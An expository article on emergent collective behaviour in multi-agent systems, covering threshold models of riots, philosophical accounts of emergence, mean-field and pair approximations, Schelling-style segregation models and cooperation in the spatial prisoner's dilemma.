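# Emergent collective behaviour beyond individual and mean-field descriptions in multi-agent systems

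## What it means for group behaviour not to reduce to individuals or averages

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents whose choices affect one another. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions by a rule, such as a person, a fish, a simulated resident, a learning program or a language model. Two simple ways to explain what such a group does are to study a single agent and scale up, or to write an equation for the average agent and apply it to all of them. People tend to call group behaviour "emergent" when these shortcuts fail, but the word covers several claims of very different strength. A small example from sociology shows how they differ.

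Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a hundred people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. (The bigger the riot, the smaller each rioter's chance of arrest, so cautious people have high thresholds.) The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred riot. Replacing the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot now stops after the first person breaks the window, because nobody else will join a single rioter.

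Suppose an observer had tested each of these people alone in an empty square. In each crowd, ninety-nine would have done nothing and one would have broken a window. An individual-level description, built only from how each agent behaves alone, therefore predicts one rioter for both crowds. It misses the first riot and is right about the second crowd only by luck. A description based on the average person does worse. It predicts no rioters in either crowd, because nobody starts when all hundred people have a threshold of 49.5.

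Anyone with the full list of thresholds can use a short calculation to work out how either crowd will behave. The group's behaviour can therefore be predicted from facts about its members, though not from the behaviour of a lone agent or the average agent.

The same calculation works for any distribution of thresholds. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(r) the proportion whose threshold is r or less. Each person riots once the proportion rioting reaches their threshold, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of a hundred whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Below that value, F(r) = r has three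 solutions, and the riot stops at the lowest. At the critical value the two lower solutions merge, and above it they disappear, leaving only the highest. Granovetter could offer no sociological reason for the jump. Crowds on either side of it have the same average threshold, so an investigator who compared only their average attitudes would find no difference between them.

### What the parts do and do not settle

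The best-known defence of the idea that groups need their own science is *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that one set of fundamental laws governs everything, including minds, and thought nearly all working scientists agreed, but argued that being able to reduce a phenomenon to simple laws does not guarantee being able to reconstruct it from them. "Psychology is not applied biology," Anderson wrote, and offered broken symmetry as a theory of how differences of quantity become differences of kind. A large collection of simple things can settle into a state less symmetrical than the laws it obeys. For example, the forces inside a piece of iron favour no direction, but when the iron becomes a magnet, its magnetisation points in a particular direction.

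That is a picture more than a test. For a test one can turn to the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, who came at the problem backwards by asking when a whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, set four conditions for a property of a system to be a mere aggregate:

- It stays the same when parts trade places or give way to similar parts.
- It keeps its character, changing at most in amount, when the system gains or loses parts.
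- It survives taking the system apart and putting it together again, however one divides it.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

The total weight of Granovetter's first crowd passes all four tests. The sum of its thresholds does too, which makes the average threshold easy to compute but of little use for predicting how many people riot. The number of rioters fails. If the one person with threshold 1 is removed, the count drops from a hundred to one. Splitting the crowd between two squares, with even thresholds in one and odd thresholds in the other, also leaves only one rioter in total. The odd square has no instigator, and nobody follows the instigator in the even square.

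On Wimsatt's account, a property is emergent to the extent that it fails these conditions and so depends on how the parts are organised. This is compatible with reduction, since one can study the organisation too. Failure comes in degrees and can look different depending on how the system is divided into parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, warned that approximations can make a system look more like an aggregate than it is, a risk that applies to any equation for the average agent.

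In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions (including the starting state), but only by simulation. This definition requires more than organisation, because there must also be no formula that gives the state without working through every step for every part.

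Bedau's standard illustration is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to foresee. A two-by-two block never changes, and a row of three flips between horizontal and vertical. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads in all directions, and nothing in the rules shows at a glance whether it will grow forever. Its growth stops after 1,103 steps. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) treats this fact as weakly emergent because the only way to get it is to play the game out. If the rule instead made every cell alive at the next step regardless, the world would still consist only of cells and a local rule, but its whole future would be obvious.

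Two features of this definition matter for groups of agents. First, whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones anyone has found. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system, and if someone later finds a formula that avoids simulation, the property was never weakly emergent. Second, a system with weakly emergent properties can still be roughly predictable to a large extent. In a variant of Life where cells are born and survive with exactly two living neighbours, a chaotic slime spreads from almost any starting pattern. Someone who has watched a few runs can confidently forecast the slime, but still has to run the system to learn which cells will be alive.

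Granovetter's simplest riots are not aggregates, but they are probably not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition either, at least when the thresholds follow a smooth curve, because solving F(r) = r gives the outcome without simulation. Crowds with friendships are a better candidate. When Granovetter let people give extra weight to their friends, repeated attempts to derive the range of outcomes analytically produced only "unmanageable convolutions", and the work moved to computer simulation. This is only suggestive, since failing to find a formula does not show that none exists. The difficulty of applying Bedau's definition is one reason for interest in information measures of emergence, which researchers can at least compute from data.

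In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for whatever is unexpected given the low-level rules. Bedau's stricter sense is more useful here, because what is unexpected depends on the observer. The moving patterns in the Game of Life are not strongly emergent, since they follow from the rules and the starting position. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case, arguing that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what seeing red is like. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and complained that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then some twenty-five years old.

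The dispute over strong emergence matters less for crowds, fish schools and markets than it may seem. A simulated population cannot behave in a strongly emergent way, because running the simulation is a way of deducing its behaviour from the rules and the starting state. For real societies, even Chalmers holds that a being that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could in principle deduce the facts of economics.

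Whether a group's behaviour is emergent depends on what counts as knowing its parts. In a 1925 definition quoted by Kim (2006) in *Emergence*, the philosopher C. D. Broad called a whole emergent only if its behaviour cannot be deduced from even the most complete knowledge of its components "taken separately or in other combinations". Observing a person alone in a square shows only whether their threshold for rioting is zero. Adding staged rioters one at a time reveals the threshold, because the person joins in once there are enough. The riot can therefore be deduced from simpler groups, though not from people observed alone, so it is not emergent by Broad's standard.

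### Whether a group-level property can be a cause

Jaegwon Kim also made the most influential objection to emergence, that irreducible higher-level properties, even if they exist, seem to have no effects of their own. Kim's examples are mental, but the argument also applies to groups. Suppose that a crowd's uproar at noon (M) causes its uproar at one o'clock (M*). The later uproar depends on what the individuals are doing at one (P*), and P* guarantees it whatever happened before. So M can cause M* only by causing P*. But M itself depends on what the individuals were doing at noon (P), and P guarantees M. If M is enough for P*, then so is P. The individuals' behaviour at noon therefore accounts for the later uproar, and M adds nothing as a cause. If P and M are both causes, every such effect has two complete causes, which Kim thought highly implausible and ill-suited to properties that are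 supposed to contribute something new.

By Kim's own account, this problem is less threatening than it first appears. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) points out that a one-kilogram vase dropped from a window scatters molecules because of its mass, although no part of it weighs a kilogram, and he finds nothing incoherent in that. If M reduces to its base, M can again count as a cause. The problem is confined to properties that are both irreducible and supposed to have causal effects.

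Bedau replies that weakly emergent properties are not like that. A traffic jam consists only of cars blocking other cars, so its causal influence is not separate from theirs. Bedau also argues that an accurate account of the individual cars can leave out part of the explanation. If a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late, one could accurately list the particular cars that delayed each worker. But the list would leave out that everyone would have been late even with entirely different cars on the road, because the density of traffic had passed a critical level.

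List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, used this sort of thought to attack Kim's premise directly. They take a cause to be something that makes a difference, meaning that the effect occurs when it is present and does not occur when it is absent. In an example they borrow from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red, so redness made the difference and crimson did not. On this view, sometimes only the higher-level property is a cause, sometimes only the lower-level one is, and sometimes both are. Which of these holds depends on the particular system, and no principle settles it in advance.

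Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, gives a counterexample to the test. Suppose the experimenters have only two disks, one crimson and one blue. If the target had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Crimson therefore passes as a difference-maker, although intuitively it is still too specific. Jäger repairs the test by requiring that a cause contain no surplus detail. The repaired account keeps Kim's principle that a property and its lower-level realiser are never both causes of one effect, but it allows the higher-level property to be the cause instead of the realiser. The repair seems right, and it still leaves room for causes at the level of the group.

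Granovetter's crowds include examples on both sides of this distinction. When thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, well above the level at which riot size jumps, a large riot still happens if a few people are replaced. The spread of thresholds, a macro variable (a quantity describing the whole group), is therefore a better candidate for the cause than any list of individuals. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, the outcome depends on one person's threshold, and the mean and spread don't explain it.

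### A mean-field equation for two options

A mean-field approximation treats each agent as interacting with the population's average or distribution instead of with particular other agents. The simplest useful version takes a few lines to build.

Let each agent hold one of two options, A or B, and let x be the share holding A. Agents reconsider at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and an agent who reconsiders picks A with probability f(x), whatever it held before. In a short interval dt, a fraction dt of the population reconsiders. A share x of those agents held A beforehand, so A loses x dt. A share f(x) of them holds A afterwards, so A gains f(x) dt. Subtract and divide by dt:

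dx/dt = f(x) − x

A state x is a fixed point if f(x) = x, meaning that the population stays in that state. A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out, which happens here when the slope of f at that point is below 1. The starting states that lead to a given fixed point make up its basin of attraction.

Suppose a reconsidering agent asks three others at random and adopts the majority choice. The chance that all three hold A is x³ and the chance that exactly two do is 3x²(1 − x), so f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Substituting and factorising gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), which has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. The one at ½ is unstable, so a population slightly above it moves to unanimous A and one slightly below it moves to unanimous B. This is a simple example of Anderson's broken symmetry, because the rule treats the two options identically but the population settles on one of them. The mean-field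 equation captures this outcome, although observing a single isolated agent would not reveal it.

Four assumptions went into this, and each can fail separately.

The equation assumes that the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone meets everyone equally. This assumption fails if the same agents are arranged in a ring and each follows the majority among itself and its two neighbours. If the starting choices are random, the equation is right about the first agents to reconsider, but it then becomes inaccurate because two adjacent agents with the same option never change. The equation predicts that the whole population will converge on one option, but the ring settles permanently into groups holding different options. Friendships in Granovetter's model break the same assumption. Someone who joins a riot only when at least 50% of the crowd is rioting would stay out if there were 48 rioters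 among 100 people. But if that person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend twice, the perceived proportion is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In simulations with friendships, the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 most often produced a single rioter, for most of the settings tried.

**The population is very large.** If the majority rule starts at exactly x = ½, the equation keeps it there forever. In a real population of a hundred, chance tips it one way or the other, and the equation cannot predict which. This is a finite-size effect, meaning that it exists because the number of agents is limited and changes as that number grows. In a starker case from Granovetter, a city contains every threshold from 0% to 99% in equal shares, and crowds of a hundred form at random. About 37% of these crowds contain no instigator and do nothing. Another 14% or so contain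 one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%, and stop at one rioter. More than half the crowds therefore fail to grow into a riot, although the city's overall distribution implies that everyone joins. Two such cities could have very different histories just because different people happened to turn up.

The original example also depends on finite size. If thresholds are spread evenly and continuously from 0 to 100%, then F(x) = x everywhere and the equation predicts no movement. In the crowd of a hundred, F is one person above the diagonal, so one more person joins at each step and the riot keeps growing.

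The derivation assumed that agents are alike, with a single f for everybody. The same form of equation can still hold when there are lasting differences among agents, or heterogeneity. If agents differ in how they respond but all reconsider at the same rate and respond only to x, adding up the equations for the separate types again gives dx/dt = f(x) − x, where f is now the average of the different responses. For people with thresholds, each individual response is a step (stay out below the threshold, join at or above it), and the average of all the steps is the curve F. Granovetter's crowds therefore follow dx/dt = F(x) − x, with the same resting points as before. The average-person description at the start failed because it averaged the thresholds first, and a person with the average threshold does not respond as the hundred people do on average. If agents also differ in how often they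 reconsider, or if they remember what happened to them, the equations generally no longer combine into one, and each type needs its own.

**Others matter only through the average.** Buyers who always take the lowest price on offer pay 50 in a market where every seller charges 50, but 10 in a market where half charge 10 and half charge 90, even though the average price is the same. With only two options, the share x holding A already fixes how many agents hold each, so the assumption matters instead in the x³ term of the majority rule. That term is the chance that three agents all hold A only if their choices are independent. If the three always agree with one another, the chance of a majority for A is just x, and the drift towards unanimity disappears.

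### Two things called "mean field"

In the narrow sense, a mean-field description tracks one number and assumes one kind of agent. Most people mean this kind of description when they report that "the mean-field prediction" failed. The name also covers descriptions that track a whole distribution, such as how many agents have each threshold, are in each state, or have each number of friends. Mean-field games, in which each agent plans its best course against the distribution of everyone else, are another example. In all these theories, no agent responds to any other agent in particular.

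For the crowd with a mean threshold of 25, the narrow theory assumes that everyone has a threshold of 25 and predicts that nobody riots. The theory that keeps the distribution predicts about six rioters just below the critical spread and nearly a hundred just above it, which is correct for a large, well-mixed crowd. Both are mean-field theories. The second remains accurate when thresholds vary, but both fail on the frozen ring because the outcome there depends on who sits next to whom, which a distribution of types does not record. A description that tracks pairs of neighbours might do better on the ring and would still be far shorter than a list of every agent.

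## Residential segregation from mild preferences

Granovetter's rioters respond to the whole crowd. A few years earlier, Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, had studied people who respond only to those living near them and who can move away. The city is a board of 13 by 16 squares. Schelling placed 138 residents on it at random, half of them "stars" and half "zeros", and left the other squares empty. A resident's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares, and each resident wants at least half of them to belong to its own group. If fewer than half do, the resident moves to the nearest empty square that meets the demand. Otherwise it stays where it is. Residents do not plan ahead.

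The moves are easier to follow in a second version, a line of 70 residents. Here a neighbourhood is the four residents on either side, and a mover squeezes in between two others. The line begins:

0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + + 0 0

The star in second place has too few stars nearby, so it moves right and settles between the eighth and ninth residents. The star in sixth place moves next and settles just beyond it. The zero that began in eleventh place was content at first, with four zeros among its eight neighbours. The two arrivals push two residents out of its range, one of them a zero, so it now has only three and wants to leave. After a third star moves in and the zero next door leaves, it has only two zeros nearby, even though it has not moved.

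Twenty-six of the 70 residents were discontented at the start. After two rounds of moves, everyone was content and the line consisted of six unbroken clusters averaging about 12 residents each. Members of a resident's own group made up 81.5% of all neighbours, although nobody needed more than half to be content.

The board gives much the same result. At the start, zeros had 53% like neighbours on average and stars 46%, which is roughly what they wanted, but 43 individuals had fewer than they wanted. Once these individuals, and others made discontented by their moves, had finished moving, the average zero had five-sixths like neighbours and the average star four-fifths. The share of residents with no neighbour from the other group rose from about 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved the discontented in a different order, that share reached two-thirds.

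Each of these residents would be willing to live in an evenly mixed neighbourhood, and on a full board a checkerboard pattern would satisfy everyone away from the edges. The simplest mean-field approximation also fails to predict segregation. If every neighbourhood had the city's average mix, everybody would be just satisfied and nobody would move. Residents start moving only because a random initial arrangement leaves some neighbourhoods lopsided.

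Segregation also depends sharply on the share of like neighbours that residents want. When they want about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they end up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When they want half, the ratio is over four to one. Schelling gave three reasons, whose effects compound. A higher demand makes more people discontented at the start, leads each mover to a place with more of their own group, and causes each move to make more of the contented residents discontented.

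Later work found a similar jump on larger grids, though not under every moving rule. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) tried 54 variants of the moving rules on a grid about 100 squares across. In 14 of them, segregation sets in once the share of like neighbours that residents demand reaches a threshold between 35% and 50%, and it persists at all higher demands. In another 20, it sets in but vanishes again at some demand between 50% and 80%, because satisfactory squares become so rare that residents can't sort themselves. Ten variants never segregate, and in the remaining ten the outcome depends on how far residents search. Segregation therefore depends on how residents look for a home as well as on what they want.

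### A quantity that selfish moves increase

Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009) exactly solved a simplified Schelling-type model in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*. Until then, such models had generally required simulation. Their city has many blocks of H flats each. Residents care only about the density ρ of their own block, the share of its flats that are occupied, and they prefer it half full. In the simplest case there is one group, and a resident's satisfaction u(ρ) rises linearly from 0 in an empty block to 1 at ρ = ½, then falls linearly to 0 in a full one.

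Suppose each block has 100 flats, and someone moves from a block with 40 residents to one with 55. The mover's satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Each of the 39 people left behind loses 0.02 because their block is now further below half full, and each of the 55 new neighbours loses 0.02 because their block is now further above half full. The mover gains 0.08, and the others lose 1.88 in total.

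Total welfare therefore does not predict where this city is heading. We need instead what game theorists call a potential, a function L of the whole city that changes, at every move, by exactly the mover's own gain. Suppose L is a sum over blocks, L = H Σ ℓ(ρ). One person's move changes a block's density by 1/H, so when blocks are large, a move from density ρ₁ to density ρ₂ changes L by ℓ′(ρ₂) − ℓ′(ρ₁). The mover gains u(ρ₂) − u(ρ₁). The change in L equals this gain if ℓ′ = u, so ℓ(ρ) is the area under the satisfaction curve from 0 to ρ.

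Total welfare, U = H Σ ρu(ρ), is the sum of every resident's current satisfaction. L is the sum of the satisfaction each person would have on arrival if the blocks were filled one person at a time. It therefore leaves out how later arrivals affect the satisfaction of those already there, an effect that a selfish mover also ignores.

In a city that is half full overall, if every block is half full, average satisfaction is 1 and L is 0.5 per resident. If the residents instead crowd into some blocks at density ρ and leave the rest empty, L per resident is 2 − ρ − 1/(2ρ), which is greatest at ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. At that density, L per resident has risen to 0.586 and average satisfaction has fallen to the same value, as the two are always equal at the maximum. Out of a hundred blocks, about 71 would be crowded and 29 empty.

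The ideal state, with every block half full, is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by moving alone. The city still leaves this state because Grauwin and colleagues allow a little noise, so residents occasionally accept a slightly worse home. When one resident leaves, the block drops below half full, and those who remain become less satisfied and more likely to leave too. This repeats with each departure until the block is empty. With low noise, the city spends nearly all its time close to the highest possible L.

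The exact solution relies on blocks in which all residents have the same neighbours. It also extends to two groups whose members care about the density of their own group, in which case selfish residents end up in single-group blocks. Simulations in which each resident's neighbourhood was instead the 108 nearest cells produced the same segregated and mixed states.

This is a mean-field theory that keeps a whole distribution, namely how many blocks have each density. A theory that kept only the city's average density would predict that everyone is perfectly happy. Although the final densities are surprising, they are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because maximising L gives them without simulation. The same reasoning doesn't apply to which blocks empty out, because that depends on chance.

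### What a few altruists do

Grauwin and colleagues also let every resident give some weight α to the effect of a move on others. At α = 1, residents maximise total welfare. But in a half-full city the ideal state becomes stable at α = 1/(3 − 2m), where m is a resident's satisfaction in a completely full block. In the example above m is 0, so a weight of one-third is enough. The usual economic argument for taxing harmful side effects suggests that a weight of 1 is needed, since movers should pay for all the harm they cause.

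Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, studied a city where most residents are entirely selfish and a few are entirely altruistic, moving only when it raises total welfare. As the share of altruists grows, average satisfaction stays flat at 0.586 at first, then climbs steeply, reaching 1 when the share is 1/(2ρ₀Q), where Q is the number of blocks and ρ₀ the city's average density. This share amounts to H/2 altruists, where H is the number of homes in a block, so enough altruists to half fill a single block are sufficient in a city of any size.

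Selfish residents crowd together as before. Altruists leave the crowded blocks, because their departure helps many former neighbours, and gather in one sparse block. Once enough altruists are there, selfish residents find the block more attractive than the crowded ones and start moving in. Their arrival pushes it past half full, so the altruists leave for another sparse block. Each time this cycle repeats, the crowded blocks lose a few residents, until none is more than half full. The effect is called "catalytic" because the altruists are never used up.

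Mixing the two types also breaks the theory based on L. *Effective Free Energy for Individual Dynamics* (Grauwin, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) showed that such a function exists only if any two people in the same block affect each other equally, meaning that A's departure would change B's satisfaction by as much as B's departure would change A's. Identical residents automatically meet this condition, but egoists and altruists do not, so the mixed city no longer maximises such a function. Its average satisfaction can still be predicted, because Jensen and colleagues derived the whole curve by tracking the density of the crowded blocks and that of the altruists' block, and their simulations matched it.

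I would not expect the effect to carry over to every city layout, and it does not.

Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, linked the blocks in a star. In this layout, selfish residents reach the best state without altruists, and adding altruists lowers average satisfaction. Yu and Jin (2025), in *Extending Schelling's segregation model from self orientation to social orientation*, used the ordinary grid and tested a more modest kind of consideration, which may be easier to imagine in practice. Movers avoided any square where their arrival would make a satisfied neighbour dissatisfied. Segregation fell, and the city settled in fewer moves with everyone still satisfied.

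### The dispute over thresholds

Residents in Schelling's model find a neighbourhood with 49% like neighbours unacceptable but are as satisfied with 50% as with 100%. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, argued that this sharp threshold causes the segregation. They simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings with equal numbers of black and white residents, who choose among vacancies with probabilities proportional to e^(βF), where F is the appeal of a neighbourhood and β is the weight of that appeal relative to chance. The city segregated when appeal had a sharp threshold at 50%, but hardly did when appeal rose steadily with the share of like neighbours. In the second case, the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every tract has the city's mix and 1 under complete separation, levelled off at about 0.1.

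Their explanation was a "cascade toward integration". When a white resident moves by chance into a mostly black area, gradual preferences make the area slightly more attractive to other white residents and slightly less attractive to black residents, so further moves of the same kind become more likely. With threshold preferences, one arrival usually doesn't change how anyone rates the area, so the cascade doesn't start.

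In surveys, white respondents' willingness to move into an area also appeared to fall gradually as its black share rose. In Detroit in 1976, about 71% said they would move into an area that was 7% black, half into one that was 21% black, 26% into one that was 36% black, and 16% into one that was 57% black. When Bruch and Mare gave simulated residents preferences estimated from such surveys, they again found very little segregation. They concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain segregation in American cities.

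Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) showed in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* that the simulations were wrong. They wrote their own code twice, in different programming languages, and could not reproduce the results. They found that gradual preferences prevent segregation only when choice is very random. At β = 1, the value used in the main comparison, even a resident with a sharp threshold picks a bad vacancy 27% of the time when equal numbers of good and bad ones are available. From β = 2 upwards, where choice is less random, both gradual and threshold preferences produced segregation.

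A model with just two neighbourhoods shows why. Let m be the share of white residents who live in the first, and suppose the same share of black residents live in the second. With gradual preferences,

m(t+1) = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m)))

An even split, m = ½, is always a fixed point. The slope of the right-hand side there is β/2, so the even split is stable when β is below 2 and unstable above it. The city as a whole therefore has a threshold, even though no individual does. At β = 3 the population settles with 93% of one group in one neighbourhood and 93% of the other group in the other.

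In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) acknowledged an error in their code and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation. They maintained, correctly, that the shape of preferences matters. When preferences are weak (β below about 5), thresholds produce more segregation than gradual preferences do. When preferences are strong, both lead to the same high level, but gradual preferences reach it faster. Van de Rijt and colleagues had reported that strong gradual preferences produce more segregation than thresholds, but this was a result of stopping the simulations after a million steps.

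The two sides also disagreed about people who actively want diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such people can still segregate if they respond to every small change in the mix and rarely choose at random. But their simulated residents were fully satisfied only at exactly 50%, and preferred being in the majority to being in an equally lopsided minority. Real respondents were less exacting, and at least 85% of black respondents in Detroit would live in neighbourhoods anywhere from 29% to 86% white. When Bruch and Mare gave both groups the black respondents' preferences, the segregation index stayed near 0.1, whereas using the white respondents' preferences for both produced very high segregation. Accepting a broad range of mixes seems to protect integration better than strongly wanting one ideal mix.

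Average tolerance therefore predicts segregation poorly, much as the average threshold did for riots. The two-neighbourhood equation does better with very little information, but it needs the shape of people's preferences and the role of chance. Schelling also warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from a segregated map, and he allowed that individual choice might rank only third as a subject, after organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor.

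## Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on grids and in small groups

Schelling's residents keep their type and change their place. In 1992 the theorists Martin Nowak and Robert May studied the reverse case, in which agents stay put on a grid and change their behaviour by copying neighbours. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who each either cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, gives the payoffs in a simple form:

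| Payoff to the player choosing | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | b | ε |

Here b, the temptation to defect, is greater than 1, and ε is a tiny positive number. Simulations usually set ε to zero, which makes cooperation and defection equally good against a defector.

In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns x per game on average and a defector earns bx. Suppose that agents now and then compare themselves with a random other agent, and are more likely to copy one who earns more. Cooperators meet defectors at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the net number who switch to cooperation is proportional to the difference in earnings. With a suitable unit of time,

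dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − bx) = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x)

This is negative whenever both kinds are present, so defectors take over any mixed population. Reasoning about one self-interested player leads to the same prediction, since defecting is never worse for that player than cooperating. On a grid, this prediction can fail.

### How clusters survive

In Nowak and May's model, each square of the grid holds one player, which plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. Playing oneself makes some sense if a square stands for a small group. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, and all players update at the same time. The rule involves no chance except in ties.

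The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* reproduces their simulation with b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start. Cooperators and defectors both persist. Clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break apart, while the overall share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 for most starting states.

A lone cooperator among defectors scores 1, from playing itself, while each defector next to it scores b, so the cooperator disappears at the next step. Four cooperators in a two-by-two block score 4 each. The defectors around them each touch at most two cooperators, so they score at most 2b. If b is below 2, all twelve surrounding defectors copy the cooperators, and the block grows to sixteen cells.

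Defectors can also spread. In a large square of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each corner defector touches five cooperators and scores 5b. The cooperators around that corner also have neighbours who touch no defectors and therefore score 9, so they defect only if 5b is greater than 9, which requires b above 1.8. Along a straight edge, a defector touches only three cooperators and scores 3b, while the cooperators opposite score 6, so the defectors there switch to cooperating if b is below 2. When b is between 1.8 and 2, defectors spread at corners and retreat along straight edges, and the pattern keeps changing.

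These numbers depend on self-play. Nowak's 2006 version leaves it out, which lowers the best cooperators' score to 8 and the score along an edge to 5. The corresponding window is 1.6 to about 1.67, and the share of cooperators is about 0.30. At b = 1.85 without self-play, only clusters of defectors keep growing.

Outside the window, the grid changes much less. At b = 1.10 in Nowak's version, most players cooperate, and a few lines of defectors run between them. At b = 1.70, a few clusters of cooperators remain among defectors in a static pattern. In both ranges the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting state, whereas inside the window most starting states lead to the same share.

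The edges of the window follow from a few lines of arithmetic, so they are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The share of cooperators is harder to classify. In the game with self-play, it tends to 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318, for the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector. Simulations from random starts reach nearly the same value, but the formula does not explain why. The exact arrangement of players is a better candidate for weak emergence. A finite grid must eventually repeat an earlier arrangement, but Nowak notes that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

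### Tracking pairs of neighbours

The well-mixed equation fails here because it assumes that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to have cooperating neighbours. Pair approximation corrects this by tracking how many neighbouring pairs consist of two cooperators, two defectors or one of each. These counts give q, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and r, the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. The approximation ignores longer-range correlations by assuming that the strategies of a neighbour's other neighbours depend only on that neighbour's strategy.

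This is enough to derive a well-known rule that Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues published in 2006. Suppose every player has k neighbours, where k is greater than 2. A cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b (b no longer denotes the temptation payoff). At each step, one random player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, slightly favouring neighbours who earn more.

Because the preference is slight, the amount of clustering is close to what blind copying would produce. Call it δ = q − r. A player who has just copied a neighbour certainly matches that neighbour, who is one of k. The player's match with each of the other k − 1 neighbours is weaker, because the copied neighbour is two steps away from them, and over two steps the clustering is δ². Clustering is therefore steady when

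δ = 1/k + (k − 1)δ²/k

One solution is δ = 1, where cooperators and defectors are never neighbours. The other, which applies to a mixed population, is δ = 1/(k − 1).

Now take a player about to copy someone, with a cooperator on one side and a defector on the other. The cooperator receives b(k − 1)q on average from its other neighbours and pays kc. The defector receives b(k − 1)r and pays nothing. Both get the same from the player between them, so the cooperator's lead is

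b(k − 1)(q − r) − kc = b − kc

Cooperation therefore tends to spread when b/c is greater than k. Without clustering, q equals r, the lead is −kc, and defectors win as before. Adding pairs to the description replaces the prediction that cooperators always lose with a testable condition for their success.

The accuracy of pair approximation depends on the network. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, extended the method to games with more than two players. Its predictions matched their simulations on rings and on random networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, but differed systematically on other networks. The approximation ignores the fact that two neighbours of the same player on a grid are often neighbours of each other. In Nowak and May's model, the outcome also depends on whether a boundary is straight or has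 a corner, which pair counts don't capture. Pair approximation can therefore explain why clustering helps cooperators, but it cannot reproduce the calculations for corners and edges that determine the payoff window.

The rule also implies that cooperation gets harder as neighbourhoods grow, until everyone neighbours everyone and the population is well mixed again. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work in which imitators on a grid stopped cooperating altogether once their neighbourhoods passed a critical size. The paper then replaces the imitators with agents that learn by trial and error from their own rewards. These agents cooperated most with about three neighbours, so smaller neighbourhoods are not always better when agents don't copy one another. With one neighbour they defected except when experimenting at random, and with twelve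 they typically cooperated for only a round at a time.

A grid does not always help cooperation. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Suppose that a clear road is worth 3 to each driver and clearing it costs 2. If both shovel, they split the cost and get 2 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get nothing. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperates, a cooperator earns 1 + x on average and a defector earns 3x. These payoffs are equal at x = ½, so half the population cooperates.

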